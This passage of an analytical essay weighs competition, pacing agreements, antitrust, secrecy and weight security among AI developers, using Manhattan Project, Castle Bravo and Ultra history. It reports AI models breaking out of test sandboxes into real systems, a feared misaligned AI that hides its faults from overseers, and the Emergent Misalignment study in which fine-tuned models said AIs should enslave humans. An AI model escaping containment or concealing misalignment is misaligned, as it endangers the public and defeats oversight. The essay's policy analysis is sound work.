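Developers also compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices push others to match them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always take more interest. He is defending his own company's strategy, and he doesn't name the practices. One public example of a company matching another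 is Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators, which he made the same day as Amodei's.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about. He also objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a faster race toward superintelligence while pulling them toward its standards. Adopting those standards would not make up for the faster race if, as he believes, even the best company's standards are far too low.

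Competition for staff or customers rewards developers only for what those people can see. Forethought argues that customers will pay for a safer system only if they can tell it is safer. The same limit applies to hiring, since a job candidate had no way to know that OpenAI's sandbox leaked.

Worried researchers who can find work at a rival developer can speak more freely. But two researchers who left Anthropic around September 2026 criticized the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon warned that companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, and that Joe Benton left the safety team to work on independent evaluations. Departures can also make the least careful developer even less careful, if its careful researchers move to more careful rivals.

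### Five chances of failure

Suppose that, over some period, each developer has a 5 percent chance of a failure that it can't contain by itself. With one developer, the risk is 5 percent. With five developers whose failures are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6 percent.

Rivals might stop some of these failures from spreading by warning the public, locking a runaway system out of their computers, or using their own AI to defend likely targets. If they contain 60 percent of failures, each developer adds a 2 percent risk instead of 5, and the total is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. This is still nearly double the 5 percent risk from a single developer. Rivals would have to contain about 80 percent of failures to bring the total down to 5 percent.

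| Developers | Risk with no help from rivals | Risk if rivals contain 60% of failures | Share rivals must contain to match one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% (no rivals) | none |
| 2 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 49% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 5.9% | 66% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.6% | 80% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.3% | 90% |

For *n* developers to be as safe as one, they must contain roughly (*n* − 1)/*n* of each other's failures. Two developers who contain 60 percent of each other's failures are slightly safer than one, so the calculation doesn't always favor a monopoly.

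The table assumes that ten developers contain failures no better than two. A supporter of competition could reasonably reply that more rivals should contain more failures. If each rival had an independent 30 percent chance of containing a given failure, the risk would be 5.9 percent with five developers and only 2.0 percent with ten. On that assumption, a crowded industry would be the safest arrangement.

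Nobody has measured how often rival developers would contain a failure. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim and the developer limited the damage themselves, so the case is not evidence of what Google or Anthropic could have done against a system that OpenAI could no longer stop.

The 5 percent figure for a single developer is also uncertain. It may be too high, because a developer with no competitors could spend extra months on a system it had doubts about and hire the most careful people from all the companies it replaced. It may also be too low, because a merged project might have larger training runs, a government determined to beat China, and fewer outside experts to notice its mistakes.

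Whether several developers pose more risk than one depends heavily on how competition affects each developer's care. If racing raises the risk at each of five developers from 5 to 8 percent, and rivals still contain 60 percent of failures, the total risk is 15 percent. If rivalry instead makes each developer careful enough to halve its risk to 2.5 percent, with the same containment, the total is 4.9 percent, about the same as for one developer at 5 percent.

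### When developers share a fault

These figures also hold only if the developers fail for unrelated reasons, which is doubtful for companies that use similar methods and sometimes the same outside testing firm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that every leading developer should act as if it had caused the Hugging Face intrusion.

Suppose that 2 of each developer's 5 percentage points of risk come from a cause that would strike all five at once, such as a flaw in a training method they all use. The chance of at least one failure falls from 22.6 to 16.1 percent, because the failures with a shared cause happen together. But rivals can't be expected to contain a fault that has disabled their own systems. If they contain 60 percent of the other failures and none of the shared ones, the chance of an uncontained failure is 7.9 percent. Even if they contained every separate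 failure, it would still be 2 percent.

A single developer using the same method would have the same 2 percent risk, so the five rivals would still have to contain about 80 percent of their separate failures to match its overall risk. A shared fault therefore brings the probability of failure with five developers closer to that with one. The damage could be much worse, though, because all five systems would fail at once, leaving nobody with a sound system to use in defense.

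### The cost of slowing down alone

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the signers included senior executives and wanted to be able to slow down if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

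The signers said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose a company rates the outcome 4 if it races alone, 3 if both it and its rival slow down, 2 if both race and 1 if it slows down alone. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down.

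That may not be the right game. If a rushed system could ruin the company that built it, racing alone might be worth only 2.5. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too. They would not need someone to punish cheating, as they do in the first game, but only confidence that the other had slowed, which inspectors could help to show.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits both versions. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, it rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. This is the clearest evidence of race pressure, because Anthropic had presented itself as the company that put caution first. The new policy also makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to hurry.

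In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident had forced the decision, and the company had listed its shares less than two weeks before it announced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research runs are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security.

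Six weeks is a long time in the AI industry. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in capability changes hands often, with developers holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Yudkowsky's adequate project would be ahead for about fifteen times as long. But the same finding weakens the claim that no company can risk slowing down. If developers lose the lead this often and stay in business, they can survive being behind for six weeks. The finding also doesn't show how far behind the second company is, and companies may have stronger models they haven't released.

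In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Views within the company differed, as some Meta employees had signed the July statement. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all held something back without an agreement, which supports Zuckerberg's view. But delays of two or six weeks, though long enough to fix known faults, are much too short for research on problems that nobody yet understands. They do little to reassure anyone who thinks alignment needs a year of undisturbed work.

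### Agreeing on a pace

In his September essay, Amodei asked for more time than that. He argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He wrote that researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, who could check that companies keep their promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

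The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already been working together for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reported that Anthropic was also developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

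An agreement to slow down is legally riskier than a shared scale, which restricts nobody. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from conspiring to limit competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

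Antitrust officials were skeptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law already left room for work on safety, and he offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both reactions and suggests a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks as a model. That policy would help rivals warn one another about a technical fault, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on when to train or release a model. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption to address safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Lawyers were still debating the question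 in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to a panel of contributors.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would enrich Anthropic, because large companies can afford to comply with strict rules and new ones can't. The objection is fair, and Anthropic's sincerity doesn't refute it. But a rule can protect an established company and also reduce danger. With the invented numbers above, cutting the industry from five developers to two would lower the risk from 9.6 to 4.0 percent, but it would also put more power in fewer hands.

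Since October, the companies have made more progress on audits than on limiting the pace of development. On December 3, those that had signed the White House accord met administration officials and agreed to dates for hiring outside auditors, setting up internal controls and convening a board committee to review compliance. None of the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) limits how quickly a company may build a stronger model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

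Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, possibly 60 to 90 days. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". If so, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay at least one generation, while 14 days might not delay any.

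A voluntary limit also doesn't restrain a company that refuses it. Amodei himself prefers regulation because it would bind developers who won't cooperate. thezvi doubts that even mandatory risk reports would bind them, since a company that doesn't take the reports seriously could satisfy the rules while revealing little.

### What rivalry has corrected

Competition has so far improved what companies do in public. It helped spread embedded evaluators from one developer to another, and two rivals published tests of each other's released models. It has done much less to improve precautions that outsiders couldn't see. Models from four companies broke into real systems during tests, so whatever one company knew about isolating such tests didn't protect the others in time.

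Holding each of five developers to a lower standard because the others will catch its mistakes makes sense only if the others can be expected to contain about four in five failures. The incidents of 2026 don't support that expectation, because the developers responsible and their victims contained them, rather than rivals. A stronger argument for having several developers is that it limits power, since a rival can prevent one company from controlling the technology without seeing inside its laboratory.

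## Whether secrecy keeps mistakes from being caught

Rival developers have mostly corrected one another's work where they could see it, and they would see almost nothing of a project that met Yudkowsky's standard of closure. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, CronoDAS raised the broader concern that secrecy leads to groupthink, but accepted that secrecy is sometimes necessary.

### How a closed project misses its own errors

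When few people see a piece of work, it is less likely that one of them will know a fact the others have missed. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments, so a result that came from a software bug or a lucky run can go uncorrected for years. People who work together and answer to the same leaders also tend to end up agreeing, and they can easily mistake their agreement for evidence.

Suppose a safety plan has a 20 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of spotting one. If ten reviewers think independently and all approve the plan, the chance that it is flawed drops below 1 percent. If all ten are in effect repeating one colleague's reasoning, the chance is still about 15 percent, even though the project's leaders see ten approvals in both cases.

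At Yudkowsky's adequate level, even people inside the project get only the information they need. A worker who doesn't know what he is handling can't tell that it is dangerous, and whoever decides what he needs to know may not understand the danger either.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project purified uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Army did not want information to leave Los Alamos. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman described how this secrecy affected safety.

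Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people under them did not even know that. The staff kept getting a measurement wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against the Army's wishes. He saw them wheeling around a container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and had not considered that it might explode until he asked.

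The Army had considered this risk. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But it did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are much better at sustaining a chain reaction. By Feynman's account, a hundredth of the amount needed for a bomb could, in water, start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

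Feynman went to inspect the plant and found it worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium piled up in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. The remedy was to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to space the boxes out. An officer told Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

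Months later, Feynman returned to check the new design, in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous build-up. He could not read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, hoping to learn whether it was a valve or a window. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real fault. He was lucky, but an outsider's naive question can expose a fault in this way.

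Feynman told the story thirty years later and liked a good anecdote. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* dates the trip to 1944 and names the plant as Y-12, but this local history site may be relying on Feynman for the rest. The danger was real. In June 1958, uranium solution that had collected in a drum at Y-12 started a chain reaction, exposing eight workers to radiation.

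Feynman also ran a group at Los Alamos that calculated the bomb's behavior on IBM punched-card machines. The young men who operated the machines did not know what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they worked nights, invented better methods and finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate. Learning the purpose of the work probably doesn't account for all of that gain, because the group had also just replaced a leader who had stopped supervising it, and it learned to run several problems through the machines at once.

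These stories are much stronger evidence against silos inside a project than against closing the project to the public, because Segrè and Feynman already had access to the secrets and nobody outside the Manhattan Project had to learn anything. According to Serber's *The Los Alamos Premier* (1992), scientists who had previously heard only what immediately affected their own work learned on arrival at Los Alamos that they would know everything, in exchange for living behind barbed wire. A defender of closure could likewise drop the need-to-know rule inside a project and still keep the project closed to the public.

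### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to absorb neutrons and produce tritium, which fuels the fusion reaction. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. But the fast neutrons in a fusion explosion also break lithium-7 apart, which produces extra tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause more reactions.

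Fallout reached the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, and the Navy did not evacuate its people until about two days later. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

Secrecy is harder to blame for this mistake than for the one at Oak Ridge. Any laboratory with a good source of fast neutrons could have measured the behavior of lithium-7. But the choice of fuel was secret, so physicists outside the program had no particular reason to measure it. An open program might have led one of them to do so, but nobody can show that it would have.

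Bravo is better evidence against the idea that free discussion among cleared experts is enough. The designers included some of the best physicists in the world, and they could talk to one another. A decade earlier, the same community had worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, done the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. Its members had no way to tell beforehand that they were right about the atmosphere and badly wrong about Bravo, though they were confident both times. Yudkowsky could cite Bravo too, since it was a first full-scale trial that produced a result its designers had not foreseen.

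Secrecy certainly slowed the correction. American officials would not tell the doctors treating the fishermen what the fallout contained. Japanese chemists analyzed the ash from the boat and published their results, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat used to work out that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium. The US Atomic Energy Commission published its own account of the fallout in February 1955, nearly a year after the test. As in the Hugging Face intrusion, outsiders could investigate mainly because the accident had reached them.

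### Why an AI project may be worse at noticing

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb learned of their error within seconds, but a team that wrongly believes its AI is aligned might get no such signal. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that people can deceive themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. If so, secrecy harms safety work more than work on the AI's abilities, because outsiders would help safety more. Bostrom adds that outsiders may care more about safety than employees do, since safety benefits everyone and employees have private reasons to want a more capable product. He notes that openness could instead let people who care less about safety into an unusually altruistic project.

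*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, describes how a secret AGI project might look. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to be responsible for determining whether the newest AI is aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. He guesses that companies already take three to nine months to announce a new frontier ability, and he expects them to keep AGI secret for longer while they use it to build its successors.

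He worries most about failures that make the AI try to stop people from finding them. Even one such failure in an AI with broad permissions could be catastrophic, he argues. He thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a misaligned AI that its few overseers believe is aligned.

On this argument, the chance of catching a mistake depends heavily on how many researchers can look for it. Suppose one qualified researcher in a thousand would notice a certain flaw. A team of 36 would have about a 3.5 percent chance of including such a person. Kokotajlo proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model a company still uses internally, and a group that large would almost certainly include one. That person would still have to see the evidence that reveals the flaw and then persuade the company that it matters.

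*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that this secrecy does not depend on anybody adopting Yudkowsky's standards. A company that expects the first AGI to win the whole market has a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Companies also have less reason to make an internal model reliable, since no customer will complain, so they are more likely to discover its faults through failures than through tests. Stix and her colleagues admit that much of their account is speculative because there is little public evidence about internal practice. The Hugging Face intrusion, fifteen months later, fits their account well.

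*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the same contrast with public release, after which companies often fix problems because people can see them. OpenAI restored the old model within days after users complained about GPT-4o's flattery. Fewer people worked near OpenAI's hacking tests, and different teams had each seen part of the problem, much as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos each held part of the information needed to see the danger. OpenAI did not need a rule of secrecy between its teams for this to happen.

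### What openness costs

Secrecy gives the leading developer time for safety work, a benefit Bostrom takes seriously. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system works. In a close race, taking those six months would mean giving up the lead, possibly to a less careful developer. A close race also rules out any safety measure that makes the AI much slower or weaker. Open code might reduce the variety of mistakes too, because developers who build on the same code will share its flaws.

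Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this kind of reason. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. His argument is more convincing for China than for smaller American companies, which have no intelligence service and could learn a lot from an announcement. He says he is not confident in his conclusion, and he would still keep the weights secret.

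### Results that outsiders could not check

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that MIRI itself would keep most of its new research internal unless it specifically decided to publish. The institute worried that its ideas might help people build more capable AI, and it wanted its researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share.

In December 2020, MIRI reported that this research push had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. In the 2022 comments, Bensinger wrote that, as he understood their view, MIRI's research had produced some results, but too slowly to matter before AGI arrived. He now wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever ones worked. That plan requires researchers to publish what they find, including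 their failures.

MIRI did not blame secrecy for the failure of its closed research, and it thought its earlier, published line of research was also moving too slowly. A hard problem and a small staff could explain both results. But because MIRI has published little of the closed work, the only assessment of it is MIRI's own, and outsiders can't tell whether it contained a mistake that someone else would have caught or a good idea that MIRI gave up too early.

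### Publishing the warning and keeping the recipe

A project could keep some kinds of knowledge secret and share others. In *Clopen AI* (2016), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asks which aspects of the research should be open and which closed. Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance.

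| What a project could disclose | How it helps others find mistakes | What a careless rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and safety case | Critics can attack weak arguments | Very little |
| Abilities and past misbehavior | Others can look for the same fault and prepare for it | Proof that something is possible, and perhaps a reason to hurry |
| Alignment methods | Others can test them on different systems | Sometimes a better product |
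| Training methods and code | Others can trace a fault to its cause | A shortcut to the same abilities |
| Weights | Others can study the whole system | The system itself |

A 2025 result shows how well the split can work. In February, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that put security holes in code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

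The researchers released their data and repeated the experiment on models with public weights. The effect was weaker in those models and many answers made little sense, which left doubt about how general it was. By June, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had reproduced it in public models with other kinds of bad examples, including harmful medical advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time and made sense 99 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in the earlier work. They also found the effect in a very small model, which other researchers could study with little computing power. None of this required OpenAI to reveal how it had built GPT-4o, and it didn't give anyone a more capable AI.

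Access still made a difference. The first team could experiment on GPT-4o because OpenAI sold a service that let customers train it further, but no such service exists for a model that a company uses only internally. Outsiders also could not examine GPT-4o's internal workings. OpenAI's own researchers did so that June, found patterns linked to the bad behavior, and showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples mostly reversed it.

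Some safety research does also make AI more capable. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published a method for training an AI on people's judgments of its behavior, partly as a step toward alignment. Developers later used it to turn raw language models into products like ChatGPT. Vanessa Kosoy commented on Yudkowsky's list that researchers cannot cleanly separate alignment from capability, though they might separate them well enough. Emergent misalignment was easy to separate because it describes a way to make a model worse. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably will usually also make it more useful.

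The split is hardest to maintain when investigators want to know why an AI misbehaved. The training details that OpenAI removed from the METR and Redwood report could help a competitor, but an investigator would also look to them for the cause.

In such cases, cleared reviewers can see the training methods without publishing them. Stix and her colleagues recommend that companies describe a system's abilities, test results and safeguards to cleared employees and government agencies before using it internally. The six METR employees inside Anthropic have more access than that, although they cannot see the architecture of its models. At Oak Ridge, a reviewer from another part of the secret program found a hazard that local staff had missed. Bravo's designers all had clearances, though, and they shared a mistaken assumption about lithium-7. Reviewers are more likely to catch such an error if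 they come from outside the project and include people who doubt its methods, but a security office may be slow to clear people like that.

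## Whether a secret program can keep its secrets

Secrecy leaves more of a project's mistakes undetected, and it gains the project time only if the secrets don't leak. At the level Yudkowsky calls adequate, major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort, and the project stays two years ahead of everyone else. He thought leaked ideas could be nearly as bad as a leaked system, and estimated that a rival with only the key ideas could build an unaligned AGI in less time and with a tenth of the labor.

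### Four spies at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what his own job required. Most of the more than 100,000 people he employed did not know they were working on a bomb. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Stalin reportedly knew about the project long before then (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

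Historians know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where the Army let scientists discuss the whole design.

| Spy | Job | What he passed on | How he was found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist on the British team | The implosion method and a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions | American codebreakers read Soviet cables that pointed to him in 1949; he confessed in January 1950 |
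| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Rough sketches of parts used to shape the explosives | Fuchs's confession led the FBI to their courier, who named him in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist, aged 19 | The implosion method | The same cables exposed him by 1950, but prosecutors never charged him; the public learned of him in the mid-1990s |
| Oscar Seborer | Engineer | Information about the bomb's design | Two historians identified him publicly in 2019 |

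Implosion means squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it can sustain a chain reaction. It was the hardest part of the design. Fuchs and Hall reported on it separately, so Moscow could check one account against the other.

Groves had relied on Britain's assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy, although Fuchs had been a communist in Germany. Yudkowsky's rule about merged projects describes this weakness. Clearance checks also missed the other three spies, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, who were all born in America. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that many researchers at American AI developers are Chinese nationals whom Beijing could pressure. The danger may be real, but the nationality screening that some people propose for AI researchers would have let in all three.

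### What the Soviet Union gained

Soviet physicists did not depend on theft to understand the science. Time reported that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had concluded from papers published in 1939 and 1940 that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any other country's. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in 1940.

Espionage mainly showed the Soviet team which route would work. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, chose to follow the Manhattan Project's path, according to The New York Review of Books. Fuchs was still reporting in September 1945, when he told his courier how much uranium-235 and plutonium the United States was producing, and the next month Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet program, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The Soviet Union tested a close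 copy of that bomb on August 29, 1949.

Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet atomic bomb program vary. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarizing the historian David Holloway's research, puts it at months or even years. A Federation of American Scientists essay reports estimates of about two years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says historians credit the spies with one to two years. Nobody can check these estimates, because they depend on what would have happened without the spies.

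The American lead lasted just over four years from the first atomic test in July 1945. If the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, they cut the lead by a fifth to a third. The Manhattan Project therefore failed Yudkowsky's security test, but the United States still had twice the lead he asks for.

It kept that lead because a bomb design doesn't supply the uranium and plutonium a bomb needs. Kurchatov's program had to find and mine uranium and build reactors, and its test came 46 months after Beria got the plan. In the earlier leak example, the rival needed only three months, because stolen weights are a finished product.

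The theft also did harm that the estimates leave out, because American officials did not know how much of their lead they had lost. In October 1946, US intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a history published by the CIA. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that the physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the wartime laboratories, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. An AI project that made a similar mistake might schedule a year of safety work when its lead was only a few months. A theft would do less harm if the project noticed it, because the project could at least hurry or warn others.

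### Hiding from the public, from an enemy and from an ally

Britain kept its wartime codebreaking secret for much longer. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park worked on decoding German military messages, producing intelligence called Ultra. Commanders usually could not act on a decoded message unless there was another plausible source for the information, such as a reconnaissance flight. German officers sometimes suspected their codes were insecure but kept trusting them until the end of the war. The British public learned the story in 1974, when former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham published a book about it.

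Moscow knew about Ultra during the war. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, gave Soviet intelligence decoded messages about German plans on the Eastern Front. He confessed to British investigators in 1964, and the public learned in 1979 that he had been a spy.

| Program | Secret from the public | Secret from Germany | Secret from the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Until August 1945, when the US government announced the bomb | Largely; captured German physicists were astonished by the news of Hiroshima | No |
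| Ultra | For about thirty years | Throughout the war | No |

A secret program is easiest to hide from the public, because most people aren't looking for it and employees face punishment for talking. A wartime enemy is looking, but it has trouble placing people inside, and border controls and censorship hinder it further. An ally may already have spies inside. The Soviet Union was an ally, and it had sympathizers in both programs who volunteered to spy or needed little persuasion.

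AI companies are most like the third case. They recruit worldwide, sell their products abroad and compete with countries their own country is not at war with. They also can't hide that the work exists.

Their employees might also have a motive like the wartime spies had. The FAS essay suggests that some of the scientists wanted a balance of terror quickly, so that neither side would be tempted to start a war. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. A project that planned to stop every other country from building AGI would give a conscientious employee the same reason to leak. This adds to Critch's argument that such plans make staff harder to trust.

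A government can also give away part of a secret on purpose. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the physicist Henry Smyth's account of the project. The Smyth Report explained how the project had made plutonium and separated uranium, but left out implosion and the details of the bomb. Groves supported publication partly because it made clear to his scientists what they could and could not discuss. Soviet publishers soon printed tens of thousands of copies in translation. Some of the time Kurchatov saved may therefore have come from a public report, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting it all to spies.

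Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, argues that the real secret was whether an atomic bomb was possible at all, and that the attack on Hiroshima revealed it. Similarly, when an AI company shows customers a new ability, it reveals that the ability is possible.

### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

RAND published the best-known scale for AI security in 2024, in a report on protecting model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each of its five levels describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

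1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who attack whatever looks easy.
3. Criminal syndicates, and insiders who steal.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state intelligence services.
5. The operations that those services treat as their top priorities.

Yudkowsky's adequate level corresponds roughly to level 4, because he says a major government might succeed with a "nonroutine effort". His excellent level, military-grade protection, is closer to level 5.

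The leading companies probably fall short of both. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, relaying a Financial Times report, says two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. Such companies can repel ordinary attacks but remain exposed to capable states. Two unnamed sources are thin evidence, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had to invest more against advanced state threats. OpenAI said it had many layers of protection and used AI in them. The reported rating is also consistent with Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that it had reached the third level of its own safety policy, whose security measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state thieves, not the most sophisticated state attackers.

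A weights file is easier to guard because it is large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the data center limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it out through that connection, which gives the guards time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in 2025 for this reason.

Specialists at a workshop for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, agreed that someone could give away a major advance in a phone call or at a party. The report covers "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 ways to obtain them and finds no clear link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

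Stolen research methods can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind could gain as much from stealing all of a leader's methods as from having about eight times as many chips. The rival would still need chips, data and engineers to train a model. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they provide only that one model.

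The RAND researchers recommend compartments, much like Groves's, as the main defense for ideas. They suggest a developer could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. This would be a sensible compromise for a company that can't afford to protect everything, and it would leave researchers freer to check one another's work. But it would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who expected leaked ideas to be enough to end the world.

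### What others have taken so far

Public evidence of theft and leakage is scattered:

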